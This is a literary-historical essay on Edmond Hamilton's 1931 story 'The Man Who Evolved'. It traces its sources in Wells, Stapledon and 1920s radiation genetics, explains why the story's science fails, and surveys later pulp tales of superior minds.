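# Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and the idea of an intelligence that outgrows human values

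## Large-headed future humans and the radiation theory of evolution, 1893 to 1930

*The Man Who Evolved* is a short story by the American writer Edmond Hamilton (1904–1977), published in the magazine *Wonder Stories* in April 1931. A biologist, Dr. John Pollard, has built a machine that concentrates cosmic rays, a form of high-energy radiation from space. He believes these rays cause evolution, and he exposes himself to them to find out where human evolution is heading. He estimates that every fifteen minutes in the machine advances him fifty million years. Two old college friends work the switch, and one of them, Arthur Wright, narrates the story. Pollard takes six forms in one night, changing from a benefactor to a would-be tyrant and then to a huge, indifferent brain. His last form is a quivering mass of protoplasm, an older term for the living substance of cells and, in the story, the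 jelly from which life began. The other friend goes mad, the house burns down, and Wright is left wondering whether all life moves in a circle.

The big-headed man of the future and the idea that rays drive evolution both predate Hamilton's 1931 story. The big-headed man first appeared nearly forty years earlier, as something close to a joke.

### Wells's man of the year million

H. G. Wells published "The Man of the Year Million" in November 1893, when he was a struggling journalist, two years before *The Time Machine*. *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow* records that he had already tried the subject in a student magazine he founded and edited. Both versions drew on a year of classes in 1884 with the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender. *Man of the Year Million*, a later essay that borrows Wells's title, says Huxley taught evolution as a game of snakes and ladders in which whoever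 seemed to be winning had the furthest to fall.

In the version that Wells reprinted in 1897, a man dozing by the fire imagines pages from an unwritten treatise by a Professor Holzkopf, German for "blockhead". The Professor argues that just as flying has shaped the bird and swimming the fish, living by his wits will enlarge man's brain, while whatever is merely animal will dwindle. Tools speed up this change, since cabs and trains do the work of legs, and a knife and fork do much of the work of teeth. Doctors already prescribe pepsin to help a weak stomach, so he suggests that chemistry could replace the stomach altogether. The one exception is the hand, which he calls the brain's teacher and interpreter. He predicts that it will get stronger and subtler while the other muscles waste.

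The resulting creature has a hairless, domed head and large, lustrous eyes. It has lost its nose, external ears and brow ridges, and its mouth is a small round hole without teeth or jaw. These people hop about on their enormous hands and feed by plunging into a basin of nutritive fluid. The Professor cites as a precedent *Chondracanthus*, a parasitic crustacean whose gut has shrunk to a useless solid cord because it absorbs food from the fluid around it. They govern their emotions by reason, and "intellectual co-operation" replaces irrational fellowship. Eventually the planet cools, and the last of these unemotional people retreat down mine shafts to follow the remaining heat.

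"The used organ grows and the unused one shrinks" can mean two things. It can mean that parents pass on the effects of exercise and neglect, as the French naturalist Lamarck held, but that is false. Or it can mean that people with the more useful organ leave more children. Wells's Professor occasionally argues the second, as when he remarks that the muscular man fails in business and does not marry, but mostly he just asserts that what nobody needs will disappear. That does happen in nature, but only where an organ puts its owner at a disadvantage, or where nothing removes the mutations (changes in hereditary material that can pass to offspring) that damage it. The Professor does recognise, as Pollard does not, that evolution is adaptation to circumstances. He writes that it "is no mechanical tendency making for perfection," and his big-headed man is a guess about what life among trains and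 examinations would favour.

Later writers kept the large-headed future human but left out the reasoning behind it. By the 1920s it was a stock figure in the pulps, the cheap American fiction magazines that published most of the period's science fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Evolution* entry calls it a cliché and adds that most pulp writers thought such people feeble and doomed. Hamilton's Pollard, by contrast, has a ridiculous body but can stop two grown men with a look.

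### Stapledon's Great Brains

The English philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon gave the idea its fullest treatment before Hamilton's in *Last and First Men* (1930), an imaginary history of the human species and its many successors. The similarity to Hamilton's story, published the next year, is notable but isn't evidence of borrowing, because any reader of the pulps already knew the image of the big-headed future human. Stapledon's version matters here because he asks at length what such a mind would want.

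Stapledon's Third Men are gifted breeders of plants and animals who decide to remake themselves but disagree about how. One party argues that machines already outclass the hand but will never outclass the brain, so they should breed for brain and leave everything else to machinery. The governing caste objects that man is an animal whose whole nature needs developing, "not one faculty at the expense of others". Stapledon grants that the rulers were partly afraid for their own authority, but he says their arguments were cogent. A minority goes ahead with the plan in secret.

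Their first near-success is a brain twelve feet across with a vestigial body. It goes insane and dies after four years. Some four centuries later they raise one that lives, its tissue spread through the pigeon-holes of a concrete turret forty feet wide, with an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for digestion. Stapledon describes it as "a huge bump of curiosity equipped with most cunning hands". Its only other strong drive is to build. It feels no fear, anger, sexual desire or tenderness, and gives even its most devoted servants only cold approval.

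At first the brain ignores the society that feeds it. Then it finds some pleasure in solving that society's problems, people come to rely on its advice, and it becomes an autocrat without having schemed for power. It wants a healthy, orderly population because it wants good service. It governs well because it has worked out an accurate psychology of its subjects. It handles them as a skilled trainer handles animals, and pretends to respect a religion it despises.

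After three thousand years the first Great Brain has others built, about ten thousand in all, because deeper research needs colleagues as capable as itself. These Great Brains are the Fourth Men. Their research goes well for another three thousand years, then stalls. They have no friendships, sports or arts to turn to, so they take their frustration out on the people around them, whose easy affection starts to make them jealous. They demand more labour and order the slaughter of all useless animals. The Third Men revolt, reasonably supposing that they only need to cut the power cables. But the Brains have secretly bred a race of slaves whom they control by telepathy, and these slaves kill everyone else except some specimens that the Brains keep in cages.

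Victory brings the Brains no closer to ultimate truth. They decide that they need a different kind of brain tissue, and spend thousands of years searching for it by experimenting on the captives, often with great cruelty. They had always known that natural humans valued things they themselves did not, and had put this down to stupidity. The experiments unexpectedly lead them to distinguish passing cravings that clear thinking would dispel from desires that survive it, including those for love for one another, art and the activity of living bodies. The captives prize these things with the same clear conviction that the Brains feel about knowledge. The Brains conclude that their worst defect is a narrow insight into values, and that it comes from having too little body and too little lower brain, which more cortex would not fix.

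The Brains cannot rebuild themselves, so they design a successor species, the Fifth Men, with a full emotional life. Their stated reason is that it is their nature "to care most for knowing", and that a more broadly based mind will know more than they ever could. They have discovered that feeling is worth having, but this is less than a conversion, because they treat feeling as a way to serve their original aim. Stapledon compares their achievement to a blind race inventing eyes by studying physics. When the Fifth Men begin to go their own way, the Brains fail to understand them and try to tyrannize over them, and the war that follows destroys the Brains. Pollard, as a limbless brain, also has only curiosity, but unlike the Brains he never notices that anything is missing.

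### Hamilton's stories before 1931

Hamilton sold his first story in 1926, to *Weird Tales*, and was soon writing full-time. He became known for space adventures in which suns collide and civilizations fall, and readers called him "The World Wrecker", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hamilton, Edmond* entry. Three of his early stories bear directly on "The Man Who Evolved".

In *The Metal Giants* (1926), a professor named Detmold builds an atom-powered metal brain, which then builds an army of robots three hundred feet tall and turns them loose on the world. Detmold's diary breaks down into scrawls in which he accuses himself of having released a terror. He defeats his creation but dies, and a friend finds him with a peaceful face, as though the victory had atoned for the harm. Hamilton had thus written about a machine that escapes its maker's control five years before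 he wrote about a man who changes himself beyond his own control.

In *Evolution Island*, published in *Weird Tales* in March 1927, radiation speeds up evolution until people can watch it happen. The story appeared four months before a geneticist announced that radiation causes mutations, so the pulps did not get the idea from that finding.

In the third story, *World Atavism* (1930), evolution runs backwards. A biologist named Howard Grant announces that he has found the cause of evolution, then vanishes. Violent crimes and strange accidents multiply around the world. Two colleagues work out that Grant has interfered with "evolution vibrations" from the sun, and that without them humanity is sliding back to a savage state. *Amazing Stories* (1930) told readers beforehand that the story assumes the sun's rays constantly improve living things.

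This is nearly the same theory as in the 1931 story, with a different source of radiation. Evolution is an outside force that pushes life up through a fixed series of stages. Blocking the force sends people back down, and intensifying it moves them further up. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Devolution* entry, Hamilton "enjoyed the cosmic pointlessness" of such reversals and often returned to them. In *The Man Who Evolved*, he fits both the rise and the fall into one evening by making the last stage the same as the first.

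### Cosmic rays, X-rays and fruit flies

Replacing the sun with cosmic rays brought the theory up to date. Wright, the narrator, calls them the vibrations "that Millikan discovered", as many Americans would have in 1931. The Austrian physicist Victor Hess had found them in 1912, when he carried instruments up in a balloon and measured more radiation the higher he went. Robert Millikan, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist in California, doubted Hess's finding at first. In 1925 he sank detectors into mountain lakes to see how much water it took to stop the radiation, satisfied himself that it came from space, and named it "cosmic rays". He thought the rays were like light of extremely short wavelength. Pollard repeats this view, though physicists showed during the 1930s that most cosmic rays are fast charged particles.

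Hermann J. Muller, a geneticist at the University of Texas, linked radiation to heredity. Mutations are rare in nature, and nobody had a dependable way of producing more. Muller exposed male fruit flies to X-rays and mated them with females specially bred to make hidden damage easy to spot. A male fly has one X chromosome, which he gets from his mother. If the X-rays had caused a lethal mutation on the X chromosome of a sperm, a bottle of flies two generations later would contain no males. Muller could measure how often this happened by counting those bottles.

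Muller published the result in *Science* in July 1927. The heaviest dose raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. About one in seven of the fertile offspring from the most heavily treated sperm carried a detectable new mutation on the treated X chromosome. Many of the changes bred true for several generations, so they were changes in the genes rather than temporary injuries. Mutations that killed the fly greatly outnumbered those that caused a visible but survivable abnormality.

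Radioactive rocks and cosmic rays have always irradiated living things. In 1928 the Berkeley chemists Axel Olson and Gilbert Lewis proposed in *Nature* that this radiation might cause the mutations that occur in nature, and so supply evolution with its raw material. The next year the geneticists Ernest Babcock and J. L. Collins reported more lethal mutations among flies kept in a San Francisco streetcar tunnel, where natural radiation was stronger than outside. Pollard is therefore right that some biologists suspected the cosmic rays, though he exaggerates when he says they had "long" done so.

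Muller himself tested the idea with a physicist, Lewis Mott-Smith, and they published their answer in 1930. Because the number of mutations rises in proportion to the dose of X-rays, they could estimate how many mutations a fly's lifetime exposure to natural radiation should cause. They compared this estimate with the number that flies actually show and found that natural radiation was more than a thousand times too weak to explain it. The gap is narrower for humans, whose sex cells absorb radiation for decades rather than weeks, but radiation still accounts for only a small share of natural human mutations. Most natural mutations are copying errors. As Asimov and Dobzhansky explain in *The Genetic Effects of Radiation*, a 1960s booklet for general readers, the jostling of molecules sometimes puts a piece in the wrong place when a cell duplicates its genes.

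Pollard's explanation of evolution had failed its main test a year before Hamilton published the story. Pollard thinks radiation causes all of evolution, including its direction, while Olson and Lewis had suggested only that it supplies the mutations.

### Why Pollard's machine could not work

Isaac Asimov remembered the story from boyhood and reprinted it in his anthology *Before the Golden Age* (1974). He wrote there that cosmic rays do cause some mutations, but that evolution happens to large populations and never to a single organism. A concentrated blast of the rays would kill a man, and people knew that in the early 1930s.

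The booklet that Asimov had written earlier with Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading evolutionary geneticist, gives the details. An adult human has about fifty trillion cells, each with its own copy of the genes. A ray that alters a gene does so only in the cell it hits. If that is a sperm or egg cell, the change may pass to a child and later descendants. A change in any other cell may cause cancer but cannot be inherited. To give Pollard a larger brain, the rays would have to make the same set of changes in trillions of cells at once, and his adult skull would then have to develop again.

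The changes would not be improvements either. Existing genes remain after a very long elimination of worse ones, so Asimov and Dobzhansky expect a random alteration to do about as much good as a random alteration to any other intricate structure. Evolution looks like progress because of selection, in which carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer offspring and carriers of the rare useful one leave more. Pollard is alone in a metal cube, with no rivals and no children being born, so stronger rays would give him more random mutations without any selection.

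The story's figures for the radiation dose are inconsistent. Pollard says that his rays are "millions of times stronger" than the natural kind. Fifteen minutes at a million times the normal strength comes to about twenty-eight years' worth of cosmic rays, which most people absorb before they are thirty without changing form. To fit fifty million years into a quarter of an hour, he would need rays nearly two trillion times stronger than normal. At sea level cosmic rays deliver around 0.3 millisieverts a year (the sievert measures radiation by the harm it does to the body), so each session would give him some 15,000 sieverts. Four or five sieverts, received all at once, will kill about half of those exposed if they get no treatment. Asimov's objection therefore holds if the rays are as strong as the plot requires. Hamilton anticipated it by having Pollard announce that he has removed the rays'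 "harmful properties". But radiation causes mutations by breaking up molecules inside cells, which is also how it kills, so removing the harm would remove the mutations too.

The story's deepest mistake is Pollard's idea that evolution follows a path to a last stage. This is directed evolution, or orthogenesis, the theory that a species develops along a fixed course whatever its surroundings. It was a respectable view when Hamilton was young. Palaeontologists used to set out the fossil horses in a straight line, from a small animal with several toes to a large one with a single hoof, as though the hoof had been the goal from the start. Later finds showed that the horse lineage had branched many times and that most of the branches had died out, and biologists gave the theory up. What counts as an improvement depends on where an animal lives. Asimov and Dobzhansky use the example of human skin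 to show that a child born with little pigment is badly off under a tropical sun, while a dark-skinned child gets too little light in a northern winter. There is no predetermined form fifty million years ahead for a machine to reach. A lineage can become simpler, as Wells's parasite did when it lost the use of its gut, but that happened because the gut was no longer useful enough to maintain.

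## The story stage by stage, April 1931

Hamilton's plot assumes that evolution follows a fixed path and sends one man to the end of it. Hamilton was twenty-six when the story came out in *Wonder Stories*, a twenty-five-cent pulp. It ran about twelve pages, judging by the contents list at Comic Book Plus, which has it starting on page 1266 and the next story on page 1278. Frank R. Paul drew its illustration and the issue's cover. The publisher, Hugo Gernsback, had started the first science fiction magazine, *Amazing Stories*, in 1926. He was also editor-in-chief of *Wonder Stories*, with David Lasser as managing editor, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wonder Stories* entry. The encyclopedia's *Lasser, David* entry records that Lasser wanted to move the field away from crude space adventure, the kind of story that had made Hamilton's name. A story with no spaceships that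 hardly leaves one room may well have suited Lasser.

According to The Pulp Magazines Project's *Wonder Stories* page, nobody renewed the magazine's copyright, so the story is free to reprint in the United States. In his 2006 introduction to the text now at litbit.ru, Bob Gay guesses that Hamilton aimed the story at Gernsback because its cosmic rays and protoplasm matched the publisher's taste for scientific trappings. Gay thinks its undercurrent of horror sets it apart from the magazine's usual stories.

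### Pollard's plan

Wright and the other friend, Hugh Dutton, trained as engineers and have gone into business. They have not seen Pollard for about five years. They know he worked under a controversial biologist in Vienna and then shut himself away in a house he inherited on the Hudson. He invites them by telegram for a weekend, gives them dinner, and explains that he needs someone to turn his rays on and off.

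Pollard's motive is generous. He thinks the people of the future must be to us what we are to the apes, and that if his method could advance everyone to that point at once, it would be sane to use it. He believes someone must first go through the stages to find the best one for all mankind. He says he knows such a stage exists, though he has not yet seen any of them.

The plan depends on Pollard to compare the stages, but each exposure alters his mind. He mentions no way to reverse the process, so the Pollard who wanted to help humanity will never get to choose among the results. Wright's and Dutton's minds will stay the same, but Pollard gives them no authority to stop the experiment.

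Dutton asks where they will stop. Pollard answers that they will stop where evolution stops, which he defines as the point where the rays no longer affect him. Under that rule he will go on to the last stage even if an earlier one is better, and he seems to assume that the last will be the best.

Pollard's one precaution is a signed letter clearing his friends of responsibility if he dies. He doesn't plan for the possibility that he will survive and become dangerous.

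### Fifty million years in fifteen minutes

To cover fifty million years in each session, the machine must speed up evolution about 1.75 trillion times. Pollard talks of a man changing only "millions of times faster than ordinarily". At a million times the normal rate, he would have to stand in the machine for fifty years to reach stage 1, so Hamilton probably never did the calculation.

The plot uses only the larger figure, and does so consistently. The first five forms say they are fifty, a hundred, a hundred and fifty, two hundred and two hundred and fifty million years ahead, and the sixth exposure brings the total to three hundred million years in ninety minutes. Pollard never explains how he arrived at the figure. He mentions no trial on an animal, so as far as the reader knows, he is the first living thing to enter the cube.

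Three hundred million years ago our ancestors were small lizard-like creatures, so big changes over that span are reasonable. But life took more than three billion years to get from single cells to people, and Hamilton returns it to protoplasm in about a tenth of that time, with nearly all of the collapse in the last quarter of an hour.

### The six exposures

Each exposure changes Pollard into a new form, numbered here from stage 1 to stage 6. Most of the powers he claims go untested because he never stays at a stage long enough to use them.

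| Stage | Claimed years ahead | Form | Powers | Attitude to humans | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | A taller, broader man with a godlike body and face | Says he could solve in minutes problems that took him years | Says he could do more for mankind than everyone now living | To see what further evolution brings |
| 2 | 100 million | A shrivelled body under a head eighteen inches from front to back | Says he could kill both friends in a moment | Contempt | To go on developing the brain |
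| 3 | 150 million | A hairless head a yard across, on tiny legs | Makes gold; moves the friends' bodies with a look; says he can read their thoughts | Plans to own them like farm animals | To turn the earth into his laboratory |
| 4 | 200 million | A grey, wrinkled head-shape with two small eyes, on two tentacles | Puts thoughts into the friends' minds | As little wish to rule them as they have to rule an anthill | To reach the last mutation |
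| 5 | 250 million | A limbless brain four feet across | Puts thoughts into the friends' minds; says it feeds on pure energy | Neither friendship nor hostility | To learn what the final form is |
| 6 | 300 million (by addition) | A shapeless mass of clear jelly | None that Wright can see | None | None |

Wright objects before the first exposure and takes hold of Pollard's arm. Pollard replies that if he backed out he would be ashamed to look in a mirror. Pollard then gestures, and Wright closes the door and throws the switch "like an automaton", though Pollard is still an ordinary man with no power over anyone's will.

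At stage 1, Dutton assumes the experiment is over. Wright then makes the most sensible argument in the story. He says that Pollard has always wanted to be one of humanity's benefactors, and that by stopping now he could be the greatest of them, because his own body would be the proof that made everyone eager to follow. Pollard has just boasted of how much he could do for mankind, but he refuses to stop. If fifty million years of evolution have done this much, he wants to know what a hundred or two hundred million would do.

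Pollard orders another session, and Wright obeys. Pollard had said before he started that he would go through stage after stage, and he is keeping to that. His wish to help and his curiosity are both still reasons to continue, so his friends cannot tell which one he is acting on.

The change in his values shows at stage 2. He now thinks the splendid figure he was fifteen minutes earlier was "half-animal". Wright warns him that he is losing his human feeling and shape, and he answers that he realises it perfectly and sees nothing to deplore. He approves of the change because he no longer has the feelings that would have made him object.

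When Dutton tries to stop the next exposure, Pollard threatens to kill him and Wright and carry on alone. He dismisses friendship as an irrational emotion that he left behind millions of years ago. Wright closes the switch "as though propelled by a force outside myself", which could mean that he is afraid or that Pollard is already controlling him. The threat is a little odd, since Pollard invited them because a man inside the cube needs somebody outside it. He may have found a way around that by stage 2, but Hamilton doesn't describe one.

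At stage 3, Pollard's contempt becomes a plan to master the planet and use it as a laboratory for whatever experiments please him. Wright reminds him that he began his work to benefit humanity, not to rule it. Pollard remembers, but calls that ambition foolish. He says he would no sooner work for the good of humans than humans would work for the good of the animals they rule. To show what he can do, he mixes some common compounds in a mortar and tips out a lump of gold. When the two men rush at him, he makes them walk backwards just by looking at them.

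After reason and force have both failed, Wright points out that if Pollard stops here, he will never know what lies beyond his present form. It seems impossible to Pollard that he could become more intelligent, but he wants to find out for certain, so he steps back into the cube. Even at his most tyrannical, he cares more about knowledge than power, which he wanted largely for the sake of his experiments. Wright's suggestion is still a desperate gamble, because each of the last two forms was worse than the one before and he has no reason to expect the next to be kinder.

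The gamble succeeds. The stage 4 creature tells them by thought that they need not fear its earlier threats, because it has no more wish to rule them than they have to rule an anthill. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since people who have no interest in ruling ants still dig up their nests. The creature still has ambitions, but they now extend beyond the earth, and it talks of soaring out to new "vistas of power and knowledge". It tells Wright to turn on the rays and he does. This is the least explained of the six throws of the switch. The creature neither threatens nor argues, and Wright says only that he felt his mind giving way under the strain.

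At stage 5 only the brain is left. It says that it can no longer feel love, friendship, ambition or pride. Intellectual curiosity remains, and the brain predicts that this will be the last human desire to disappear. People are now safe because that desire has nothing to do with them, and no longer because the creature has better things to want than the earth, as it did at stage 4. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brain in a Box* entry describes it as a giant brain "in an imprisoning cube". The brain does lie in the cube, but the cube would hardly hold it if it can move and act without limbs, as it says.

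The brain expects one more mutation, into a form higher than itself, and wants to see it. A reader could easily forget this and remember the story as ending with a superior mind too lofty to bother with us.

Dutton clutches Wright's arm and begs him to get out. Wright says that he wants to stop but can't, because he has "got to see" the end. So at the last exposure Wright, who works the switch, wants the same thing as the brain in the cube. He presents himself throughout as acting under compulsion, and at stage 3 he clearly is. But he moved like an automaton for the first exposure too, when Pollard had only waved at him. He is also the only sane witness left, and he has some reason to play down his own part.

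When he opens the switch for the last time, the brain is gone. He reaches out to touch the jelly on the floor of the cube and screams.

### Pride without mirth

Pollard seems to lose his emotions one at a time. Friendship has gone by stage 2, when he can still be angry and says that he is glad he went on. Mirth has gone by stage 3. When the stage 3 head first speaks, Wright hears pride in its voice, yet a few lines later it remarks that its old wish to benefit humanity would stir its mirth, if it could feel such an emotion. Pride without amusement seems strange, and it can look like carelessness on Hamilton's part, but it is consistent with losing emotions separately. The brain at stage 5 lists ambition and pride among the things it can no longer feel. Hamilton does not explain why the emotions go in this order, with affection lost so much earlier than ambition.

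Pollard is less consistent about who he is. At stage 3 he insists that he is no more the Pollard they knew than Wright is an ape of millions of years ago, which makes it easy for him to disown Pollard's promises. Yet the later forms again say "I" when they refer to anything that has happened, including the threats made at stage 3 and the time when the brain was a man like Wright. Hamilton may have used "I" only because he needed a pronoun.

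His predictions are poor as well. The stage 3 head doubts that any greater intelligence is possible, but it has one fifteen minutes later. The stage 5 brain claims to be aware of planes of existence that humans cannot imagine. Its one remaining desire is to know what the sixth exposure will do, yet it makes no attempt to find out in advance. It expects to become something higher, but the exposure turns it into jelly and destroys its mind before it can learn the result.

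The blogger mporcius (2013), in *Three stories by Edmond Hamilton from Asimov's Before the Golden Age*, takes the story to imply that intelligence and knowledge "can expand the scope of human evil or engender apathy and despair". The first half fits stage 3 well, since Pollard becomes a tyrant only once he has the power to be one. The second half fits stages 4 and 5 less well. The creatures lose interest in people but are as eager as ever to go on, and the despair is Wright's rather than theirs.

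### Wright's two readings of the ending

The fire leaves Wright without proof. The authorities believe that Pollard died in it and that the shock drove Dutton mad. Wright has kept quiet until now, and he half hopes that nobody will believe him.

Wright is sure that what he touched was simple protoplasm, and he draws two possible conclusions. The first is that life climbs from protoplasm through ages of pain and struggle only to become protoplasm again, and may repeat this without purpose, here and on other worlds, for as long as the universe lasts. He compares this to a cycle in which nebulae form suns, the suns burn out, and the dead suns collide to make new nebulae. The second is that the circle is "a cycle in appearance only", and Pollard has undergone some change that humans cannot understand. Wright says he does not know which is true, and that the first haunts him.

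The second reading has a little support earlier in the story. From stage 3 onwards, Pollard keeps telling his friends that they can't grasp what he has become, and the brain expects to become something higher. But each of those forms did things that Wright noticed, such as putting thoughts into his head, while the jelly only quivers. Nothing Wright sees supports the idea of a hidden higher state, and it is hard to think of anything he could have seen that would count against it.

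The first reading has problems too. Wright, an engineer, identifies the stuff by sight and touch while terrified. He generalizes from one man in one untried machine to the future of the whole human race. He never considers that the sixth dose of radiation might simply have broken down Pollard's body.

He also calls the jelly "the last mutation of all" and the turning point of an endless cycle, but it can't be both. Pollard's test for the end of evolution was whether the rays stopped having any effect. A seventh exposure would have left the jelly unchanged if it was the end, whereas it should have started evolving again if life moves in a cycle. But Dutton was by then smashing up the laboratory, and nobody tried a seventh exposure.

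## Later stories of superior minds and the story's reputation, 1931 to 1977

In August 1931, four months after Hamilton's story came out, *Wonder Stories* printed a letter in which the writer Clare Winger Harris sorted all the science fiction written so far into sixteen kinds of plot. Hamilton's story fits two of them, "super intelligence" and "ray and vibration stories", but none of the letters in that issue mentions it. Its reputation came much later, mostly from one admirer. In the meantime, the magazines printed many other stories about minds that surpass ordinary people's, and their writers disagreed about what such a mind would want.

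### Superior minds in the magazines, 1931 to 1938

The most similar story, John Taine's novel *Seeds of Life*, appeared that autumn in *Amazing Stories Quarterly*. Taine was the pen name of the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. The novel's superman starts out as Neils Bork, a technician at a Seattle laboratory who is helping to set up a two-million-volt X-ray machine. A review at Fantasy Literature describes him as an alcoholic who is always bungling things. Bork tries to kill himself with the X-rays but turns into a handsome genius instead. He renames himself De Soto and invents a way to send power without wires. He secretly means to use this equipment to irradiate humanity so that its unborn children degenerate (Glenn 2016, *Best 1931 Adventures (4)*) into reptiles (Glenn 2013, *John Taine*). Then his own transformation begins to reverse.

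Pollard at stage 3 means to keep people as livestock, but De Soto goes further and would leave them no human descendants. Pollard's case reveals more about what intelligence might do to a person, because he starts out kind. Bork was surly and wretched before the accident, so De Soto's cruelty may just be Bork's bitterness with more intelligence. Taine also calls De Soto only "a partial, accidental anticipation" of the race that humans are slowly becoming, which leaves open whether that race would be kinder.

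In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), the superior minds are machines, and one of them narrates the story. Campbell was twenty-two and would later become the most powerful editor in science fiction. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts that people in the story have built machines that think and work on their own, leaving most people with nothing to do. When aliens invade, the machines side with humanity and redesign themselves in a single night to beat the aliens. A human scientist explains that a machine can change far more quickly than a living thing. Humanity dies out anyway. The machines' successors become what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "pure consciousness", and the narrator, the last of its type, is by then obsolete too. Campbell's machines outgrow people at least as far as Pollard does, but they never turn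 against them.

Harry Bates, a former editor of *Astounding*, published "Alas, All Thinking!" there in June 1935. A man named Charles Wayland wants to know why his college friend Harlan Frick, a physicist with an IQ of 248, has given up science for golf, fishing and night clubs. According to ITTDB's *Harry Bates* page, the explanation involves a trip to the future with a meditative young woman named Pearl. Frick has seen the large-headed people that humans will evolve into. They want only to think, and they are gradually dying out, unlike Hamilton's Pollard, whose curiosity destroys him in one last experiment. The podcast Chrononauts (2023) calls the story bleak, though Frick's response is also rather funny, since he treats his own intelligence as an early symptom of the decline.

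Hamilton returned to the subject in "Devolution" (*Amazing Stories*, December 1936), but in this story evolution reduces intelligence. As SFF Remembrance retells it, two biologists and a pilot go camping in Quebec to look for jellyfish-like creatures that the pilot has seen from the air. These are the Arctarians, single-celled visitors from space who can read minds and kill with a thought. They kill two of the men, who have tried to shoot them, and search the inherited memories of the third, Woodin, for news of a colony that their people founded on Earth long ago. Woodin turns out to be descended from the colonists. Radiation from the earth's rocks had made them grow extra cells, then bones, claws and hair, and they lost some of their mental power with every change. According to mporcius, dinosaurs and apes tried to send a telepathic call for help, but their minds were already too weak. The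 visitors leave in disgust, and Woodin shoots himself.

In Hamilton's 1931 story, Wright wonders whether the jelly in the cube is really something higher. Five years later, Hamilton wrote a story in which the higher beings, the Arctarians, are jelly. He evidently did not think that a simple body had to mean a simple mind. The later story doesn't settle what Pollard became, though, because the Arctarians hold conversations and Pollard's jelly only quivers.

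He also reused Pollard's machine. In "A Million Years Ahead", published in April 1937, a biologist builds a cosmic-ray projector with a second setting that undoes the change, a precaution Pollard never took. The biologist needs that setting because, as wikifiction (2017) reports, the people of the future are telepaths who can control ordinary minds. By November 1938 the idea was familiar enough for Amazing Stories (1938) to advertise Thorp McClusky's "Monstrosity of Evolution" on its contents page with one line about a man who discovers the secret of cosmic radiation and evolves into something monstrous.

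The kindest of these minds looks much like Pollard at stage 5. In E. E. Smith's *Galactic Patrol*, which *Astounding* serialized in 1937 and 1938, the hero Kim Kinnison has a teacher from Arisia, a planet of very old and powerful beings. With great mental effort, Kinnison sees what is supposedly his teacher's true form, a giant brain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes this brain as benign, unlike others in the genre that enslave people by mind control. The Arisians want civilization to survive an ancient enemy. Over the series they guide it in secret for ages, then hand the job to Kinnison's children and depart. They also deceive people and arrange their marriages to produce better offspring, so their benevolence includes treating people partly as breeding stock. Still, the Arisians care what happens to lesser minds, and Smith saw no difficulty in giving a brain that concern.

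### Why the superior mind is usually cold

Smith was in the minority. Science fiction writers have usually portrayed superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking, as indifferent and amoral. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* entry suggests that this portrayal may be sour grapes, because people dislike the thought of having only a minor place in evolution. It adds that people picture evolution as a bloody struggle, and so "half expect that a race of geniuses would treat us cruelly". The entry offers Taine's novel as a prototype.

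If sour grapes were the reason, writers would disparage the superior mind to make readers feel better about not having one. Bates does this, and his readers can return to ordinary pleasures with a clear conscience. Pollard's collapse into jelly could give the same comfort, but his first transformation could not, because Hamilton makes him so splendid at stage 1 that Wright wants all humanity to become like him.

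The expectation of cruelty explains De Soto, who attacks the next generation much as a rival species might. It explains Pollard only as far as stage 3. After that he becomes less hostile as he evolves, when a bloodier idea of evolution should have made him more so. Bates's thinkers don't want to hurt anybody. The Arctarians think no more of humans than humans think of laboratory mice, but they regard aggression as beneath them and say that they killed in self-defence. Campbell's machines are on humanity's side. The Encyclopedia's explanation is much better at explaining cruelty than indifference.

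Hamilton's story suggests a simpler reason for indifference. He took from Wells the idea that feelings belong to the body, so Pollard loses his feelings as his body shrinks. This assumption about anatomy produces a cold brain whether or not the writer resents clever people. It also fits Bates's story, but it does not fit De Soto, who has a magnificent body and is cruel, or Smith's Arisian, who appears to have no body and is kind.

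A cold superintelligence is also easier to write. According to the same entry, readers often have to take a fictional superintelligence on trust, since neither they nor the author can follow its thoughts. A creature that considers people beneath its notice has no reason to explain itself, but if it were benevolent, the author would have to work out what it would do for them.

### Reprints and critics

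Publishers reprinted *The Man Who Evolved* on and off for half a century. It appeared in a London collection of Hamilton's stories, *Horror on the Asteroid and Other Tales of Planetary Horror*, in 1936. Mort Weisinger reprinted it in the November 1940 issue of *Startling Stories*, which he edited, and Leo Margulies and Oscar J. Friend included it in their 1949 anthology *From Off This World*. Isaac Asimov was the next to reprint it, twenty-five years later.

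*Before the Golden Age* (Asimov, 1974) collects, in nearly a thousand pages, the magazine stories Asimov loved as a boy, and "The Man Who Evolved" is the first story in the book. He was eleven when it came out. He called it the first science fiction short story, as opposed to a novel, that impressed him so much it stayed in his mind permanently. His remarks in the same book on a later story, "Devolution", help explain why. SFF Remembrance quotes him as saying that stories with sad, ironic or paradoxical endings "struck me harder than those with conventionally happy ones", and that remembering them gave him the courage to try such endings himself. The ending of "The Man Who Evolved" is also sad, ironic and paradoxical.

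Asimov also thought that stories like this could interest readers in science even when they got the science wrong. It seems odd to mporcius that a scientist would pass over the story's suggestion that intelligence can do harm. The complaint is fair, because Asimov corrected the story's biology but didn't address its view of intelligence, even though his own career rested on the opposite view.

The other champion was Leigh Brackett, a science fiction writer and screenwriter who was Hamilton's wife. She included the story in *The Best of Edmond Hamilton*, published in April 1977, two months after he died. In her introduction, she praised his skill in fitting an enormous theme into "the neat and perfect compass of a short story".

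A blog review, also titled *The Man Who Evolved*, treats the same quality as a fault. The reviewer complains that Hamilton packs a novel's worth of ideas into too little space, so he tells the story through talk and thought, with little action. The reviewer partly forgives him because Dostoevsky's characters also talk a great deal, and Hamilton at least changes Pollard's body, where Dostoevsky would only have let him speak.

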